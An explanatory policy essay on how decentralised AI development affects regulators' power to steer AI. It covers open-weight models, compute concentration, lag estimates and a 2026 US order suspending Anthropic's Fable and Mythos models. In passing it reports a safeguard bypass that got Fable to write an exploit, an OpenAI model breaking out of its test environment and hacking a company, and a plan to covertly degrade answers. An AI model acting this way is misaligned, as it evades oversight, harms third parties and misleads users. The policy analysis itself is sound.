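# How decentralised AI development affects regulators' ability to steer the technology

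## What regulators try to steer, and who builds AI

In decentralised AI development, many independent organisations can build or modify capable AI models without one another's permission. At any given time, though, only a few companies, the leading developers, train the most capable models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Smaller firms, university groups and online communities often start from a model that someone else has trained and published.

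Governments want AI to help find new drugs but not to help anyone make a weapon, and some want it to advance more slowly, at least in rival countries. How far they can act on these aims depends partly on how many organisations can build the technology and where those organisations sit in the production chain.

### One model, from the chip factory to the user

Composer 2, a model for writing software that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026, shows how long that chain can be.

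Building a large model begins with thousands of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an extremely concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. This makes chips a choke point, a stage that few suppliers control and others cannot easily do without. Composer 2 depended on it twice. Its ancestor came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that trained the earlier Kimi K2 on H800 chips from the American designer Nvidia, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025). Cursor then did its own training on Nvidia's newer B300s.

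Data centre operators wire the chips together into clusters. The term "compute" refers to both this hardware and the calculations it does. A few very large companies own the compute they need, but most developers rent it from cloud providers. Outside China, three of these providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The next step is training. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Because the weights hold what the model has learned, anyone with a copy of them has the model.

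The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures needed: 15.5 trillion tokens and 1.04 trillion weights, of which the model uses only 32.6 billion on any one token. Pre-training therefore took roughly

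6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times as many as K2's pre-training used. A figure like this, above which legal duties begin, is called a compute threshold.

Moonshot followed K2 with Kimi K2.5. According to NVIDIA (2026), the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 January 2026 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and Nvidia began hosting a copy the same day. K2.5 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users of a closed model never hold the weights and instead send requests to servers that belong to the developer or a licensed host.

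Cursor built Composer 2 by training an existing model, K2.5, in two further stages. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first as more pre-training on data that was mostly code, and the second as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Further training of an existing model on chosen material is fine-tuning in the broad sense, and it produces a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing others. On Cursor's in-house test, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor drew that test from its own engineers' coding sessions, so it may favour a model that Cursor trained for the same kind of work. On the public Terminal-Bench, the rise was smaller, from 47.3 to 61.7. Even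 so, a company that had not pre-trained the base model itself came close to the leading developers in one valuable speciality.

Nor did the work happen in one place. Cursor's training job used processors in three regions. A hosting company, Fireworks AI, ran copies of the model in the United States and Europe to produce the practice attempts, and each site fetched the latest changes to the weights, a handful of gigabytes at a time, from ordinary cloud storage. Training across distant sites under one coordinating organisation is distributed training. (Decentralised training is something else: many parties contribute computers and no single organisation is in control.)

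In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described its arrangement with Cursor, through Fireworks, as an authorised commercial partnership. But the weights were already public, so another firm could have downloaded them and begun similar work without approaching Moonshot.

A developer can also build on a model without having its weights. In distillation, it trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can spread the abilities of closed models as well as open ones, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because the student needs a teacher to imitate.

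The last stages are hosting and use. Each time someone puts a question to a trained model, the host's chips compute the answer, a step called inference. Cursor gives Composer 2 tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. Programmers use the model and tools together as one product, and may not know that the model's development began in Beijing.

If a government had ordered Moonshot to withdraw K2.5 in April 2026, Moonshot could have taken down its download page, but private copies on other people's machines would have kept working. So would Composer 2, because Cursor had its own weights by then. Cursor later built a successor, Composer 2.5, from the same saved version of K2.5. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which is also open-weight and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

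### What counts as steering

Steering AI means deliberately influencing which systems developers build, how fast they build them, or on what conditions they release them. Regulators need different tools for each.

Steering the direction of AI means influencing which capabilities and designs developers pursue. A government might want models that read X-rays well, or models that know little about dangerous viruses. Steering the pace means speeding up or slowing down development, either for everyone or for a particular country. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, one aim was to slow China's technological advance. Regulators can also set conditions of release, which are the things a developer must do before others get the model, such as testing it, reporting the results or adding safeguards. The 2023 executive order favoured this approach, requiring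 companies to share the results of tests in which specialists try to make a model misbehave.

Regulators' aims can conflict. Public funding for computing time may draw researchers towards medicine, but it may also speed up the field as a whole.

Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" for something close to steering, but they include influence over who builds AI as well as over what they build and when. The definition here excludes who builds AI, because the question is how the number and kind of builders affect government power.

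Two examples show the difference between steering AI and enforcing a rule on its use. In the first, a health ministry pays for computing time for any team that develops diagnostic models. The ministry is steering, even though it forbids nothing and nobody has to take the money, because it aims to change which models exist. In the second, a consumer-protection agency fines a company for running a chatbot that poses as a bank employee and collects passwords. The agency is enforcing a rule on use, because it punishes a harmful use and leaves the underlying model unchanged and available to other customers.

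A fine may also lead other firms to redesign their products, and the agency may hope it does. The word "deliberately" in the definition cannot settle every such case, but the terms of the penalty often can. If the agency also requires the company to test every future model before release, that requirement is steering, even though it was imposed along with the fine. The distinction matters because an agency can fine a fraudster without knowing who trained the model, but it has to impose a testing duty on someone who controls a release.

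### Which public bodies hold which powers

"The regulator" is usually several bodies with different powers. Legislatures can create duties, set penalties for breaching them and approve spending, and the other public bodies mostly get their authority from laws legislatures pass. Oversight agencies apply those laws to particular firms. Depending on the statute, they can demand documents, investigate, impose fines or take a product off the market.

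Export-control authorities decide which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. Because they regulate the seller, they can influence foreign developers outside the reach of domestic law, provided those developers need something the country's firms sell. Rented computing power is a gap in such controls, and the 2023 order included a know-your-customer provision meant to help close it. A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who its customer is, before or during service.

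Standards bodies write technical specifications, often with heavy industry participation. Firms can generally ignore a standard unless a law or contract gives it weight. European law does this for harmonised standards by presuming that a firm that follows one has met the legal requirements it covers.

Testing institutes examine AI models and develop ways to measure what they can do. They employ some of the government's best experts on the technology but have no power to compel anyone. The 2023 order required companies to share test results and separately gave the new AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, the job of developing evaluation standards. Where companies have no legal duty to share, an institute has to ask developers for access, and they can refuse.

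### Collingridge's dilemma

Any of these bodies must also decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why this is difficult in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee what exhaust fumes would do to cities, and by the time people could see the harm, whole economies depended on cars.

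The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

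In Collingridge's account, control weakens with time as investments and habits build up around a technology. Regulators can also lose control as development spreads across more developers. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, each of which can be good or bad. Nuclear power had poor knowledge conditions because serious accidents are rare and complicated, but good control conditions because the danger was concentrated in a fairly small number of plants run by technically competent organisations. The article describes much poorer prospects for controlling general-purpose capabilities, where monitoring and enforcement are more decentralised. It also lists AI among the technologies whose boundaries are so loose that a rule may cover the wrong activities, or small technical changes may be enough to escape it.

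AI today fits both descriptions. The leading developers somewhat resemble the operators of nuclear plants, while the makers of derivative models resemble the diffuse case. A technology can now pass from the first condition to the second within hours, when a developer publishes a model's weights. Collingridge's early period, when effects are unknown but change is still easy, may then be very short. A government can face the problems of both stages at once, with a model whose effects nobody yet understands and whose copies nobody can recall. Oversight also becomes harder as the number of actors grows. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that manual human review may fail when rules must work across a very large number of actors, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

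Yet Collingridge himself saw advantages in decentralisation. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them are so expensive to undo. In Genus and Stirling's summary of his view, a system of many small units leaves society more options than dependence on a few very large ones. A frontier AI data centre has most of the features he warned against, so on this view a field of many small developers ought to be easier to correct.

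The argument is strong, but it fits AI imperfectly. Small units preserve options only if they differ from one another, and a hundred models derived from the same one may all share its flaws. Collingridge also thought that competition could narrow the range of choices when every rival is improving the same design. And he cared about how hard a remedy is to apply. One small developer can easily correct its own model, but it may be prohibitively difficult to correct a mistake in weights that thousands of strangers hold.

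An order to change course, slow down or hold back a release works only if it reaches someone who can comply. For a closed model, that is the developer. For K2.5, it was Moonshot until the company released the weights. After that, it was Moonshot for its next model, Cursor for Composer 2, each host for its own servers, and any other holder for their own copy. How does a government's power to steer AI change when its orders must reach so many recipients?

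## How far AI development has spread, layer by layer

The number of people or companies a government has to reach depends on which layer of AI production it wants to influence. Three companies supply more than 90% of the computing power in new AI chips. At the other end of the chain, anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make a derivative model without telling anybody.

"Decentralised" also has four meanings that people often confuse: many developers, developers in many countries, many owners of compute, or no coordination of the work. Moonshot directed all the training of its K2.5 model, so the training was centralised, although having a strong developer in Beijing adds to the number of countries that can build such models. Once Moonshot published the weights, other organisations could develop the model further without coordination, as Cursor did, but publication created no new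 owners of compute.

When an American company trains one model across several of its own data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra in 2023, the training is centralised in all four senses. A single developer in a single country owns the hardware and directs the run, so a government could stop it with one order. People sometimes call such distributed training decentralised because the machines are far apart.

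### Chips and the clusters built from them

In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million of its H100 chips, or 65.5% of the total counted by the data-graphics site Voronoi. (One H100 equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches an H100's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic.) Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Nvidia and Google together had about 87% of the total, or 92% with AMD. These figures are quite uncertain because most sellers don't disclose unit sales. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public datasets on the industry, has to estimate Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue.

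Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make their leading AI chips, and TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

A few buyers get most of the finished chips. According to Epoch AI, whose data miss some owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Ownership therefore became more concentrated over the same two years that open-weight models were spreading.

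The owners of compute and the developers of leading models are only partly the same companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five big owners for their hardware. A researcher there guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were running worldwide. That is under a quarter, though the share would be higher if fewer of the chips already sold were running. Google DeepMind and Meta account for a good part of the rest, but a regulator that watched only the famous laboratories would still miss a lot of hardware that could train a model.

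### The most capable models

In October 2026, three American-owned companies held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Several developers are close behind the leader. In late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the same index, a Meta model scored 155 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 1 September, the top four models on that index were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it did not produce the ranking.

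A regulator concerned only with the best model therefore has to deal with three companies, but the number rises to perhaps ten, several of them in China, if the concern is a capability that the best models had six months ago.

### Open-weight models, derivatives and applications

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models by most measures. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and grouped them by where their developers are headquartered. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States only in late July 2025. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

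Downloads are a crude measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the numbers, while a company that stores one copy and serves millions of users from it may count once. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of all downloads, and Qwen's lead comes largely from these. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, leads with 47% of downloads.

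Lambert and Brand also looked at which models people run, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different hosts. Chinese models' share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most-used models each month, so the zero is partly an artefact, but Meta's share did collapse. An open-weight policy built around Meta in early 2025 would have been focused on the wrong company by the autumn.

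Derivative models are harder to count. Lambert and Brand rely on a tag in which the uploader names the base model, and they leave out derivatives with five downloads or fewer. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen and 11% from Llama, and Google's Gemma has held a share of about 10%. So three publishers supply the starting point for roughly nine in ten new derivatives, although far more people make them. This gives the three publishers a lot of influence over direction. If Alibaba left some kind of dangerous knowledge out of its next Qwen, most new derivatives would begin without it. (Their makers could try to add it back.)

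Applications have spread furthest. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. No regulator has a list of such projects. But larger applications tend to rely on a host, and some hosts of open-weight models have become very big. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Fireworks, which hosted Composer 2 during its training, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's interface for outside developers handled at the end of March.

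### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. A condition that binds only the leading developers can keep a capability under control for roughly that long. After that, people can download something similar from a developer who never accepted the condition.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

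The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require a decade of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

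The higher figure comes from simulated networks that the model has to break into by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The networks also lacked active defenders, and when a model stalls partway, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill to continue or failed to keep track of a long task.

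Closed models made a big jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. Open-weight models later did. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new networks.

For capabilities in general, the latest estimate from Epoch AI is four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier average,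 for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. So Epoch found the general lag widening a little while AISI found the cyber lag shrinking, and neither result looks like a firm trend. (Epoch's own cyber estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months.)

Extrapolating the lag of open-weight models is risky. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to two years of scores on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a lag of 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a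 month earlier. The lag grows until the next open-weight release, so a figure for a single day can mislead.

Most of these numbers are probably too small, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The clearest example is DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results placed it level with closed models about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, found it about eight months behind, using tests fixed in advance, some of them private. V4 Pro scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public software test, but 44% to 78% on a private one that CAISI had built.

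Comparisons of released models also understate the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, because they leave out whatever the leading developers have not released. Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, and general indexes miss specialist models like Composer 2. Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the gap, with the longer end more likely for difficult, unfamiliar work.

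### Why capabilities spread while the lead persists

Followers catch up partly because developers publish their methods. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score. It described its training method in a paper that *Nature* later published. Distillation and fine-tuning also let followers build on models that others have paid to train.

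The falling costs of training and running models also matter. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less.

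Leading AI developers can keep their advantage even as training gets cheaper, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and better algorithms then make every FLOP ten times as productive. A developer with only 10²⁴ FLOP can now reach that capability, which the paper calls the access effect. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can now train a model that would previously have needed 10²⁷, which it calls the performance effect. The larger developer still has a hundred times as much compute as the smaller one, so it will probably discover new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

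Epoch AI's data show both effects. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and scores 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, less than three years later, took a little over a quarter as much compute and scores 148. The leading models also improved, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159 three months after K2.5 came out. But a large compute budget does not guarantee a lasting lead. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147, although Epoch's speculative estimate is that it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much as K2.5. Public benchmarks may overstate K2.5's capabilities, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

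Regulators can take more comfort from the performance effect for some capabilities than for others. If they are concerned about which country has the strongest AI, the leader's continued advance is what matters. But some skills, such as help with making a pathogen, become dangerous at a fixed level, and the access effect will eventually put that level within many people's reach, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

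Rising costs tend to concentrate AI development in the few organisations that can afford them. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Grok 4's estimated training compute is more than twenty times GPT-4's. Leading developers also hold back some of their strongest models, for commercial or safety reasons. They can use these models in their own research, while other developers cannot query them and so cannot distil them.

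*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argued that regulators were assuming large models and large data centres, and that five trends might undermine this assumption: models would become smaller, more decentralised, more open, easier to augment and easier to train without detection. The results have been uneven. Models have clearly become more open and easier to augment. The prediction about size was half right, since small models dominate downloads but the best open-weight models have grown to trillions of parameters. Ownership of compute has become more concentrated.

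### How many organisations a regulator would have to reach

The table gives a rough count for each layer. Only the figures for chip design and base model publishers follow fairly directly from market shares, which are themselves estimates.

| Layer | Organisations needed to cover about 90% of activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 3 | Shipments in late 2025, from Voronoi |
| Chip manufacture | 1 (estimate) | TSMC's four large American customers designed about 97% of those chips |
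| Large computing clusters | 15–25 (estimate) | Five owners have 71%, from Epoch AI; assumes the next largest have 1–2% each |
| Most capable models | 3 at the top, about 10 within roughly six months of it (estimate) | Index scores in 2026, from Mantell and Stewart and others |
| Open-weight releases | About 6 (estimate) | Downloads to March 2026, from Lambert and Brand |
| Derivative models | 3 publishers of base models, but thousands of makers (estimate) | New derivatives in February 2026, from Lambert and Brand |
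| Applications | Tens of thousands or more (a guess) | No reliable count |

Alibaba and Meta account for about 70% of downloads of open-weight models, and DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Google account for most of the rest. Ranking developers by use instead of downloads would give a different top six, and that list will probably change next year.

A government may have no authority over the organisations in a layer, even where the table shows only a few of them. The United States is home to all three chip designers, the five biggest owners of compute and the three companies at the top of the index. The European Union has none of these, but it has ASML and one of the open-weight publishers, Mistral. The US government has no direct authority over Alibaba, whose models underlie most new derivatives.

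Influencing 90% of AI development also serves some aims better than others. A government can do a great deal with that influence if it wants to slow the field down or push it towards medicine. If it wants to ensure that nobody builds a model for designing pathogens, it has to look at the remaining 10%.

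## The case that a few large developers are easier to steer

The worry that decentralised development weakens public control rests on a simple argument:

1. An order needs a recipient who is able to carry it out.
2. When only a few firms lead, a regulator can know, inspect and command all of them.
3. The spread of development removes such recipients.
4. Therefore the spread of development weakens steering.

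The best evidence for this argument comes from June 2026, when the US government sent a letter to one company and two of the world's most capable models went out of service within hours.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch each exchange) to block help with hacking.

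On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

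The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had worded their requests so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the two sides' disagreement over how much the bypass mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that it amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and found that its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit, even the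 small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials early access to future models, along with staff and computing time for testing them.

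The order was very effective at setting conditions of release. In 18 days the government obtained a change to one model and commitments about later ones. The government could not have done the same with Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could do everything described in Amazon's report.

### The legal basis and its critics

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had never before used that regulation to require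 a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The hardest legal question is whether answering someone's prompt counts as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never receives the model's weights or code. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought it did not already apply.

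Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little merit in the argument that access to a model is as good as release because users can extract its abilities by distillation. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case as one of two readings. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. An Anthropic customer, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

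Others objected to the procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy in private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules for everyone. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

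Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order drove users towards models Washington cannot control. The day after the letter, China's Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised borderless access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order can have affected only the timing and marketing of these releases, which Graylin and Rosenwasser call responses to it, because nobody builds such a model in a day. They are more persuasive in their broader point that foreign customers now know an American model can become unavailable overnight, and that the next order will not affect those who leave.

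### Voluntary testing, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much softer executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out any mandatory licence. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

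Officials finished the detailed framework by August but kept it secret. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies travelled to Washington on 4 August to go through it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that were not at the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

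This way of working suits a concentrated industry, because the government can meet the main developers together. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May the government's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A student who fine-tunes Qwen would not be invited to such a meeting and has no published text to consult.

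The framework is also not quite as voluntary as it looks. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that firms now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Mayer Brown describes how, on 26 June, another developer, evidently OpenAI, released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The government didn't need a letter, probably because Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier.

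### How far the premises hold

The first premise holds for giving orders, but a developer may be only partly able to carry them out. Anthropic could obey the June letter only by doing far more than it required, because it could shut off the whole model but had no way to shut off access only for foreigners. Legislators can require better controls. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July and hacked another company. Their bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. In November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin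 and Ford, 2026).

A government can also steer by paying for the models it wants, though. The conclusion that a few large developers are easier to steer therefore follows when governments give orders, but it may not follow when they use subsidies or other inducements.

The third premise needs rewording. When Moonshot and Z.ai became serious developers, Anthropic did not disappear, and it could obey an order as well as before. What shrank was the share of a capability that an order to Anthropic controls. For the routine bug-finding in Amazon's report, that share was already small in June. For the advanced hacking skills of Mythos it was close to the whole, but not for long. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Had the June order stayed in force, it would have kept those skills scarce for about five months. (A recipient disappears completely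 only when a developer publishes a model's weights, and then only for that model.)

Where developers are therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. One capable developer in Beijing is a bigger obstacle to US regulators than fifty American firms with closed models. Commerce could send the same letter to all fifty. It would take longer, and some would hire lawyers, but each could comply.

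### What a regulator gives up by relying on a few firms

The second premise is the weakest. A regulator can easily identify three or ten companies, but inspecting them is harder because they know their models far better than it does. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that if only a few firms had full access to the strongest models, they would have an information advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to constrain them.

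The launch of Fable showed how this could happen. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic planned to make the model's answers subtly worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Independent researchers feared that they could no longer benchmark the model because they would be unable to tell whether its answers were weak or had been deliberately degraded. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the company backed down after the protests. Government testers with direct access can avoid this problem, but they still depend on Anthropic if it also supplies the computing time and some of the experts for their tests, as it has promised.

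A second danger is regulatory capture, where regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. Howard argues that if newcomers need a licence to build a model as good as the current best, whoever controls the licensing board decides who may compete, so established firms have a strong reason to try to influence it. A concentrated industry makes that easier, since a few rich companies can agree on what they want and each will gain a lot from getting it.

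There are signs of such influence, though not of capture. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the June executive order. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The scale would help governments decide when to act. These companies probably know more about jailbreaks than anyone else, but they would be helping to define when a government should act against them.

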